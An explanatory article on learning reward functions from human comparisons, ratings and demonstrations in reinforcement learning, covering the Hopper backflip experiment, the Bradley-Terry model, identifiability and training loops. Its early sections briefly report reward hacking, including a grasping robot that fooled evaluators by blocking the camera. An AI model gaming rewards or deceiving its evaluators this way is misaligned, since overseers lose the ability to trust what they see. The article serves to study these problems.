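# Learning reward functions from human feedback in reinforcement learning, and why it takes large trajectory datasets

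## Reward functions, trajectories and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. Usually an engineer writes that rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the agent's behaviour instead, and a learning algorithm infers a reward function from their judgments. The method has spread well beyond robotics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists applications in games, image generation and the training of large language models.

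### The basic terms

Hopper is a one-legged robot in a physics simulator. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained it to do backflips, as OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes. The simulator advances in small time steps, and the software controlling Hopper is called the agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the height of the body and the speed of each joint, and chooses an action, which is how hard to turn each of three joints. The rule it uses to choose is called the policy, and is usually a neural network. At the start of training the policy is random, so Hopper moves randomly.

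A trajectory is the time-ordered record of what the agent observed and did. In symbols it is $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$, where $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$ and $a_h$ the action taken there. One attempt at a backflip, from the first crouch to the landing or the crash, is a trajectory. A segment is a short stretch cut from a trajectory; for Hopper it lasted 1.5 seconds. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number to each situation and action, and the return adds up those numbers along the trajectory:

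$$R(\tau) = R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1} R(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, unless $\gamma = 1$, when the return is a plain sum. Training gradually changes the policy to raise its average return, so a usable reward function for the backflip has to give a clean flip a higher return than a hop, a stumble or a fall.

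### Why hand-written reward functions fail

For comparison, the OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height, the effort in its joints and its backward slide, but it has no term for landing upright. Hopper flipped with this reward, but less elegantly than the version trained on human judgments.

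A reward function for driving is also hard to write by hand, and more is at stake. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give the car +1 whenever its speed gets closer to that of the car beside it, and −1 whenever the difference grows. This reward ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind. Each gap needs its own term, and the designer has to balance the weights by trial and error.

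An agent that maximises an incomplete rule will often find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues collect examples, including agents that pile up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Many tasks, such as answering emails or running a business, come with no score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue for learned rewards on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be no easier than finding it.

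Human evaluators can also misjudge behavior. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators approved, and the team had to add depth cues to the picture.

### Why a person cannot score every step

People can recognise a good backflip, but they can't feasibly replace the reward function by scoring each action as it happens, because there are too many actions. Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), the research paper behind the experiment, gives segment lengths that imply 10 to 40 steps per second for its robotics tasks, so 70 hours is roughly 2.5 to 10 million steps. At three seconds per judgment, even the lower figure would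 take a person more than 2,000 hours. Kaufmann and colleagues add that training would have to stop and wait for each score, and that people find it hard to give numerical scores consistently.

People can instead judge a small sample, and a reward model, which is a reward function learned from data, can estimate the rewards for everything else. To teach Hopper the backflip, a person compared about 900 pairs of clips in under an hour. The clips total about 45 minutes of footage, or about 1 per cent of what Hopper did. A statistical formula called the Bradley-Terry model relates the person's answers to the reward.

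### What people can be asked for

Demonstrations demand the most of people, who have to produce the desired behaviour themselves. Inferring a reward function from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a well-known case that Arora and Doshi recount, researchers recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and used the resulting reward to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Demonstrating behaviour for Hopper would be hard, because the person would have to control three joints of a body quite unlike a human one. An agent trained from demonstrations also has difficulty outperforming its demonstrator, and people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave.

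Ratings take much less work. The person watches one recording and either marks it good or bad or gives it a number, from 1 to 10 in the definition used by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. However, it is hard to use the scale consistently. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that, in a study with eight participants, people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns, where a simulated rater would have given similar ones. Policies trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse. A good-or-bad rating is quicker still, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that more questions are needed because the rating is so coarse.

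In a comparison, a person picks the better of two clips, so they need no scale. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. Their contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and were told to judge only what happened in the clips, not what led up to it. This instruction mattered because the two clips usually began in different situations. However, each answer carries only about one bit of information. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on so little information can mistakenly reward a feature that merely tends to accompany good behaviour.

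To give a correction, a person changes an imperfect trajectory into a better one, for instance by pushing a robot arm towards where it should have gone. Earlier methods treat the push as evidence of the person's reward function. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving objects in the scene instead of the robot. Every correction contains a comparison, since the corrected trajectory is presumably better than the original, but the person has to notice that the behaviour is poor and also know how to improve it.

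Researchers have not settled which kind of feedback is most informative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, comparisons leave fewer candidate reward functions than demonstrations or corrections do. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, whereas the other two kinds only relate trajectories that share a starting point. The proof concerns the total information each kind of feedback could provide, so it does not show that one comparison is more informative than one demonstration. Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments and found them broadly competitive, though the best kind varied by task. However, they generated the feedback by computer, so their results do not account for differences in human effort and error.

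### Why zero reward explains any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has a mathematical problem that more careful recording cannot fix. If the only requirement is that the observed behaviour be optimal, then a reward of zero for every situation and action, $R(s,a) = 0$, is always a solution. Every trajectory then has a return of zero, so every policy has an average return of zero and all policies are optimal, including the demonstrator's. This solution is useless because it gives Hopper the same reward for flipping as for lying still.

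Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and proposed picking the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a later approach that adds the assumption that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$. Under this assumption, all trajectories would be equally likely if the reward were zero everywhere, so a demonstrator who performs one backflip after another is strong evidence against zero reward. Several reward functions can still fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour in a single setting cannot resolve this ambiguity, but that observing behaviour for the same reward under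 two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can.

Comparisons rule out the zero solution more directly. If all rewards were zero, any two segments would have the same return, and a judge who makes no mistakes would call every pair a tie, so one clear preference from that judge shows that some rewards are not zero.

### From rankings by experts to clips for anyone

Two research groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. One of them, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, followed with *APRIL* (2012), in which the agent showed an expert one whole trajectory at a time and the expert said whether it beat the best so far. About 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning on two small tasks, although a program stood in for the expert. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson,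 Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) replaced whole trajectories with pairs of short snippets, which are easier to judge. It also used an automated expert, and it needed a simulator that could start both snippets from the same chosen state. Christiano and colleagues (2017) removed that requirement, used neural networks instead of hand-made features, and had people without special training make the comparisons. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but the human time rose less than tenfold because the clips lasted only a second or two.

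### Steps, trajectories and labels

A statement that reward learning "needs a lot of data" can refer to the steps the agent takes while it learns, the trajectories available for people to judge, or the labels people give. These quantities differed by orders of magnitude for the backflip.

| Quantity | Backflip | With a simulator | Without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the agent takes | Millions, over 70 simulated hours | Cheap: computer time | Dear: real time, wear and risk |
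| Trajectories available for judgment | Enough for about 168,000 separate clips of 1.5 seconds | Cheap: a by-product of training | Dear: someone has to record each one |
| Human labels | About 900 | Dear: a person's time | Dear: a person's time |

With a simulator, only the labels are scarce. Christiano and colleagues' software drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair it showed to a person. Without a simulator, labels are about as hard to get as before, and the other two quantities become scarce too. Akrour and colleagues faced this problem because they wanted to train swarms of physical robots, for which they considered simulators too slow and too inaccurate. A technique that halves the number of labels needed does not relieve a shortage of trajectories, and any extra recordings still lack labels.

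The shortage is most severe when the trajectories have to come from particular individuals. An entity is an individual whose behaviour or preferences someone wants to model, such as a person, vehicle, patient, animal or firm. Per-entity trajectory data records each identified entity's situation and actions over time. The NGSIM dataset of real traffic, which Arora and Doshi use as their example, contains the trajectories of individual cars on freeway entry ramps. A researcher can use it to see when one driver braked and how large the gap was at that moment, which aggregate data such as the ramp's average speed would not show.

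A second example is a patient under treatment, whose record would give tumour size, toxicity and drug dose month by month. Akrour and colleagues used a simulated version, in which a few equations make a higher dose shrink the tumour and raise the toxicity. A computer can simulate twelve months of treatment almost at once, while a hospital needs a year to record them. The equations also cannot replace a particular patient's record until someone has fitted them to data about that patient. This problem does not arise with Hopper, because the researchers wanted to train the simulated robot itself.

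## How comparisons become a reward function

The person who taught Hopper to flip only picked the better clip in each pair, so the reward model had to infer each step's reward from those picks.

### One comparison, step by step

Call the two segments A and B. The reward model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is a neural network that takes one step at a time and outputs a predicted reward $\hat R(s,a)$. Adding up these predictions gives each segment a predicted return:

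$$\hat R(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \hat R(s_t, a_t)$$

The sum has no discount factor, so it assumes that people do not mind whether the good moment comes early or late in the clip. The Bradley-Terry model then converts the difference between the two returns into a probability that the person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

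The expression on the right is the logistic curve. If the returns are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.731, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Next, the algorithm compares the prediction with what the person answered, using the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)$$

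If the person picked A, then $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave A. For a tie, $\mu_A = \mu_B = 0.5$. If the person answered "can't tell", the software discards the pair. Training reduces the total loss over all the comparisons collected so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

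The algorithm reduces the loss by gradient descent. The slope of the loss with respect to A's lead is $P(A \succ B) - \mu_A$, the predicted probability minus the actual answer. If the person picked A, the update raises the predicted rewards along A and lowers those along B. The update is tiny if the network already gave A a probability of 0.99, and large if it gave A 0.01. Because the predicted rewards in a clip are added together, the loss calls for the same adjustment to each step's reward, so a single comparison cannot separate a good take-off from a good landing. The network can learn the difference only from other comparisons that combine similar take-offs and landings in different ways.

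### A worked example

Suppose the network predicts a return of 3 for A and 2 for B. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. If the person picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. If the person picks B, the loss is $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$.

Under the plain formula, a person picks the worse clip only about once in 22,000 comparisons when the better clip leads by 10. Real people make mistakes more often than that, however obvious the answer, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. A random answer favours A half the time, which changes the probability from 0.731 to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$ and the loss to 0.345. The table shows how the assumption changes the loss and the push, which is the size of the slope.

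| A's lead | Person picks | Loss, plain | Loss, 10% random | Push, plain | Push, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.313 | 0.345 | 0.269 | 0.250 |
| 1 | B | 1.313 | 1.231 | 0.731 | 0.606 |
| 5 | B | 5.007 | 2.882 | 0.993 | 0.107 |
| 10 | B | 10.000 | 2.995 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The assumption makes little difference when the two clips have similar scores. But when a person prefers a clip that the network scored 10 lower, the loss is about 3 instead of 10, and the gradient is close to zero. A single careless click therefore can't change the network much, but a network that is confidently wrong also learns almost nothing from a correct answer.

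### What comparisons cannot settle

Even unlimited comparisons don't fully determine the reward function. The simplest example is its zero point. If the network adds 5 to the reward of every step, the totals for two 30-step clips both rise by 150, so the difference between them stays the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the agent on them.

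The choice of zero point for the reward is harmless when all attempts have the same length, but it can reverse the goal when their lengths differ. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If each step gives +1 instead, the best policy avoids the goal forever, yet comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same. Researchers often force all attempts to have the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is part of the reason.

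Rewards can also have more than one zero point. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one item to another, notes that scores are comparable only between items that a chain of comparisons connects. If people compare flips only with flips and walks only with walks, their answers don't show whether a flip is better than a walk. A neural network will still output rewards for both, but the gap between them depends on how the network happens to generalise.

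The scale is open too, unless something fixes the amount of noise in people's answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one in which the noise follows a logistic distribution with scale $s$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))/s}}$$

Multiplying all rewards and $s$ by ten leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model sets $s = 1$, so one unit of reward is the lead at which people prefer the higher-reward option 73 per cent of the time. If someone with identical taste answers more erratically, the fitted rewards shrink. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that comparisons cannot determine both the scale and the reward differences without further information. One remedy is to attach known margins to three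 comparisons that form a loop. The reward differences around the loop sum to zero, so the scale can be calculated from what remains, provided that the margins do not also sum to zero.

If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would be less informative, because they would show only the order of the clips. Knox and colleagues show why this matters with a gamble. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, since its average return is +0.5, but not if the prize is 9. A perfectly consistent judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the answers are the same whether or not the agent should gamble. In theory, a noisy judge's error rate would distinguish the two cases. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the judge would prefer safety to a prize of 9 about once in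 8,100 answers, and to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000. Telling these rates apart would take more answers than anyone is likely to collect.

Finally, comparisons constrain sums, and many different per-step rewards have the same sums. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function a given kind of data can never detect. An important family is potential shaping, which takes any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each situation and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

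$$R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For Hopper, let $\Phi$ be 2 in the air and 0 on the ground, with $\gamma = 1$. The new reward adds 2 when Hopper leaves the ground and subtracts 2 when it lands. Every complete attempt starts and ends on the ground, so its return is unchanged, and comparisons between complete attempts can't distinguish the two rewards. A clip that starts on the ground and ends in mid-air keeps the extra 2, so comparisons that include such clips can reveal the difference. Short clips cut at arbitrary points therefore contain information about the timing of rewards that whole trajectories lack.

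Skalse and colleagues suggest that such ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Potential shaping is harmless if the aim is an optimal policy, since it never changes which policies are optimal, though it can make learning faster or slower. In the 2017 simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 1,400 computer-generated comparisons did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

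### When no reward function fits the answers

People's actual choices may rule out the assumption made so far, that some reward function explains their answers. Suppose people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C 73 per cent of the time. A's score then leads B's by 1, and B's leads C's by 1, so A's must lead C's by 2, and people should prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. If they do so only 60 per cent of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that scores can match such figures exactly only if the leads add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A.

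The same paper considers people who do not pay full attention to every pair and fall back on a habit, such as choosing the more concise answer. If their attention varies from pair to pair, their choices will generally fail the loop test, and the fitted reward can reverse the ranking they would give on reflection. A consistent habit is harder to detect because it passes the test perfectly, and the network learns the habit as if it were the goal.

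Researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model without testing whether it holds. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Two teams that ask the same people about different pairs can therefore end up with different reward functions, even with unlimited data. Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model is exactly right when the process that produces the data draws the winning and losing items independently of each other. A researcher can meet this condition by generating good and bad examples separately, but an ordinary person's choices between two clips don't necessarily meet it.

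### What people judge in a clip

The method above scores each segment for the Bradley-Terry model by summing the rewards in it, a quantity known as the partial return. Knox and colleagues think this is the wrong score. In one of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows the car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

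They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest average return that any policy can achieve from situation $s$ onwards. If the environment involves no chance, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[R(\text{segment}) + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

For example, in the grid where every step gives a reward of −1, two clips might both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In the first, the agent walks towards the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. In the second, it walks away and ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will be equally likely to prefer either one. The regret model applies the same logistic curve to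 the difference in regret and predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first clip.

When outcomes depend on chance, the full definition sums $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ over the steps, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. This sum measures the quality of the decisions regardless of luck. For example, it counts buying a lottery ticket as a mistake even if the ticket wins, whereas the partial return would include the prize.

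#### The identifiability proof

Knox and colleagues prove that if an infinite dataset of regret-based comparisons contains every possible pair of segments infinitely often, any reward function that fits it perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true one. An optimal segment has a regret of exactly 0 and any other segment has more, so the segments ranked highest are exactly the optimal ones. Together, these segments determine which actions are optimal in each situation, and therefore every optimal policy. Two reward functions that produce the same comparisons rank the same segments highest, so they have the same optimal policies. The proof holds whether the judges are noisy or perfectly consistent.

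The partial-return model has no such guarantee. It can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes, as in the gamble, and when attempts differ in length, as in the grid. Knox and colleagues add a third failure, which occurs when segments are a single step long. The discount factor then has no effect on the partial return, so comparisons give no information about how much the future should count. Language-model training usually treats a whole answer as one step, so it falls into this category.

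#### The evidence from people

The proof assumes that people judge by regret. To test this, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move carried a small penalty that depended on the road surface. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. After removing answers from people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every route and see which of the two better predicted the participants' choices.

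Regret predicted people's choices between routes better than partial return did, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 with regret, 0.62 with partial return and 0.69 for random guessing, which correspond to giving the chosen route a typical probability of 57, 54 and 50 per cent. People's choices also varied with how much a route improved the vehicle's position, even among pairs with the same difference in partial return.

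The difference was larger when the researchers used the answers to learn reward functions. With between about 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, the team had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model's results, and without them that model did worse than a policy that moved at random. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters when labels are scarce, but it comes from one small game whose rules and rewards the participants had just learned.

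Regret is also harder to use. Calculating it requires the optimal values $V^*$ for a reward function that keeps changing during training. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a set of policies prepared in advance, with a reward that was a weighted sum of known features. They also had to assume that people recognise optimal behaviour, which becomes less plausible as the task gets harder.

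#### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object to that assumption. They imagine a robot that has to reach a treasure in a grid. A person mistakenly believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right beside the treasure, and therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that uses the regret model and knows the grid does not wrap round will wrongly conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

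Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the bootstrapped return, $R(\text{segment}) + V(\text{end})$, where $V$ is the person's estimate of what will follow. This estimate may be wrong, and the learner fits it together with the reward function. In the treasure example, the fitted $V$ is high on the left edge and the reward is still at the treasure. They prove that this method separates the reward from $V$ under two assumptions. The person's preferences between complete futures must follow some reward function, and their preferences between clips must match their preferences between the futures they imagine coming next.

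They also compare what happens when the learner assumes one model and the person follows another. The table shows whether unlimited data would lead to a reward function that matches the person's goals.

| Learner assumes | People choose by partial return | People choose by regret | People choose by bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Only if their beliefs are correct | No |
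| Regret | No | Only if their beliefs are correct | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Yes | Only if their beliefs are correct | Yes |

The positive result for partial return is consistent with Knox and colleagues' counterexamples. Marklund and Van Roy consider tasks that never end, where the reward's zero point makes no difference, and allow conditions that rule out the other failures.

The bootstrapped return is the safest choice in theory, but its extra flexibility requires more data. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although there were only 25 rewards and 25 values to learn. They recovered the same goal from two simulated people, one of whom wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the estimates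 of future reward then cancelled out.

They have no experiment with real people. They cite the well-shaped rewards of 2017 as a sign that people's choices anticipate future rewards, but a program made the 1,400 comparisons behind that observation using only the true partial return, so human anticipation cannot explain it. Knox and colleagues' experiment is better support, since their participants did take the end of a route into account.

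#### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer to suit the preference model, instead of changing the model to suit people. Christiano and colleagues did this informally when they told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with the delivery game.

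The first experiment displayed each route's partial return or regret beside it. Participants' answers moved towards whichever number they saw, and the learned rewards improved in both cases. This shows only that people can be influenced, since nobody can display these numbers when the reward function is still unknown. A second experiment therefore taught people to work out one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. Both groups' answers fitted the intended model better than those of an untrained group, but a closer fit did not always produce a better reward function. Training in regret led to better reward functions, while training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones.

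The training was also hard to transfer. When participants learned a method in the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards, only those trained in partial return kept using their method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to judge regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. Rewording the question takes much less effort than training, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

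### Ratings instead of comparisons

If people give ratings, the network can learn to predict them directly, usually by minimising the squared error. This is a pointwise loss. A researcher can also train the network to predict the difference between two ratings, which is a pairwise loss on the same data. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which works better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when using the difference helps.

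Suppose a rater gives two answers to an easy question 8 and 6, and two answers to a hard question 4 and 2. The harder question lowers both ratings by 4, and a network that cannot model this shift will make errors trying to fit it. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the shift and leaves a difference of 2 for each question. But it also removes information about how answers to different questions compare. If the answers to each question are nearly alike in the respect that matters, their differences reveal little, and absolute ratings from different questions would have been more useful.

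Lee and colleagues prove that neither loss is always better when the reward function is a weighted sum of features. In a simulation with 200 situations and eight actions in each, the pointwise loss always did better when there was no shift, as long as the data contained at least some of the rarer actions. As the shift grew, the pairwise loss became the better of the two.

Lee and colleagues then trained simple reward models to choose between a language model's answers, using ratings from three existing reward models instead of people. With 64 or more rated answers per question, the pairwise loss did better for all three. At 512 answers per question, it cut the shortfall from the best available choice by 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent. With 800 training questions, this required more than 400,000 ratings, far more than most projects could collect from people. The analysis also concerns differences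 between numerical ratings, and they leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss. Their results do not show whether it is better to ask people for ratings or comparisons.

### Asking for reasons

People who compare two clips usually know why they preferred one, and could give a reason with little extra effort. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simulated off-road robot. For 350 pairs of routes, people picked the better one and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The network was trained to predict both the choice and the reasons, using the usual cross-entropy loss plus a smaller term for wrongly predicted reasons. The researchers then trained the robot on the sum of the learned reward and an ordinary hand-written one.

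They also tried penalising large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, since comparisons do not determine the reward of each step. This remedy needs no additional human feedback. The table gives the results for the higher of the two weights on the learned reward. Approval is how often three people preferred a policy's routes without knowing which policy had produced them.

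| Training the reward model on | Robot reached the goal | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and the smoothness penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped, but the penalty, which needs no extra human feedback, helped more, and adding reasons to it brought no clear gain. At the lower weight, using both gave the highest success rate, 78.3 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for the penalty alone. Because the differences are small and there were only three judges, the experiment does not show that reasons are worth collecting when the penalty is already used.

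### Choosing the best of several

A person can also choose the best of $N$ items instead of comparing two. The software then pairs the winner with one of the losers, either a random one or the worst, and trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. This method is common for language models, and with $N = 2$ it is an ordinary comparison. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what reward function is learned from such data.

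In the simplest case, where the loser is an independent draw from the same source as the candidates, the learned reward ranks all items correctly, but the gaps between them depend on the number of candidates, $N$. For an answer better than 90 per cent of the candidates and another better than 45 per cent, each additional candidate widens the gap between their learned rewards by about $\log(0.90/0.45) = 0.69$, even if people's opinions of both answers stay the same. The size of a learned reward can therefore reflect how the dataset was built as well as how strongly people feel.

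Wider gaps are easier to learn from a few examples. But with a large $N$, almost every pair contains one of the very best items, so the data contain few comparisons between mediocre ones. In a simulation, larger values of $N$ were better with little data, but with 8,192 pairs or more, $N = 2$ was as good or better. With 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 percentage points.

Pukdee and colleagues then used real prompts and a language model's answers, with an existing reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs from best-of-16 choices gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 ordinary pairs. This took a quarter as many labelled pairs but twice as many answers, 32,768 instead of 16,384. They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when generating the items is the bottleneck. A large $N$ therefore suits a robot in a simulator, where extra trajectories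 are easy to generate, while a small $N$ suits cases where each trajectory is a recording of a real patient or driver.

The saving in labels also depends on how people make the choice. Pukdee and colleagues state that a knockout tournament finds the best of $N$ items in at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, rounded up, but that formula gives the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 items has four rounds and 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 best-of-16 choices would take 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. Best-of-16 saves human effort only if people can pick the winner at a glance. They might do that with a page of images, but 16 video clips would take much longer to watch.

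## How the agent and the reward model are trained together

A reward model learns only about behaviour that appears in the clips people compare, and an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Hopper moves at random at the start of training, so its first clips contain no backflips for people to choose. The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* therefore trains the agent and the reward model at the same time, while people keep judging the agent's latest attempts.

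### The training loop

Three processes run in parallel:

1. The policy acts in the simulator and produces trajectories. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. The software cuts pairs of segments from the most recent trajectories and shows some of them to a person, who picks the better one in each pair.
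3. Gradient descent refits the reward model to the comparisons by reducing the cross-entropy loss, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

The three processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps training with the current reward model while a person is still deciding what feedback to give. This avoids the delay that makes step-by-step scoring impractical.

The drawback is that the reward function changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected, because others had already used them successfully with changing rewards. On the robot tasks, they also adjusted a bonus for varied actions to keep the agent exploring. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later reported comparable success with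 Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action. The training loop therefore does not depend on one type of algorithm.

The first comparisons came from an untrained policy. They made up a quarter of the total on the robot tasks and 500 of the 5,500 for each Atari game. For Atari, the team also trained the reward model on these comparisons before the agent began to learn, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model might settle permanently into bad behaviour.

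Christiano and colleagues also had to prevent the simulator from revealing the goal. If an attempt ends whenever the robot falls over, the ending gives the agent information about the task. They removed such endings and covered the score display in the Atari games with a black patch.

### Three reward models instead of one

A single network outputs a reward for any clip, even one unlike any that people have judged, without indicating how reliable that reward is. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of three networks. Each network learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The agent trains on the average of the three predicted rewards.

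The software also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It draws ten candidate pairs for every pair it will show. Each of the three networks predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first clip in a pair, and the software picks the pairs for which these predictions have the highest variance.

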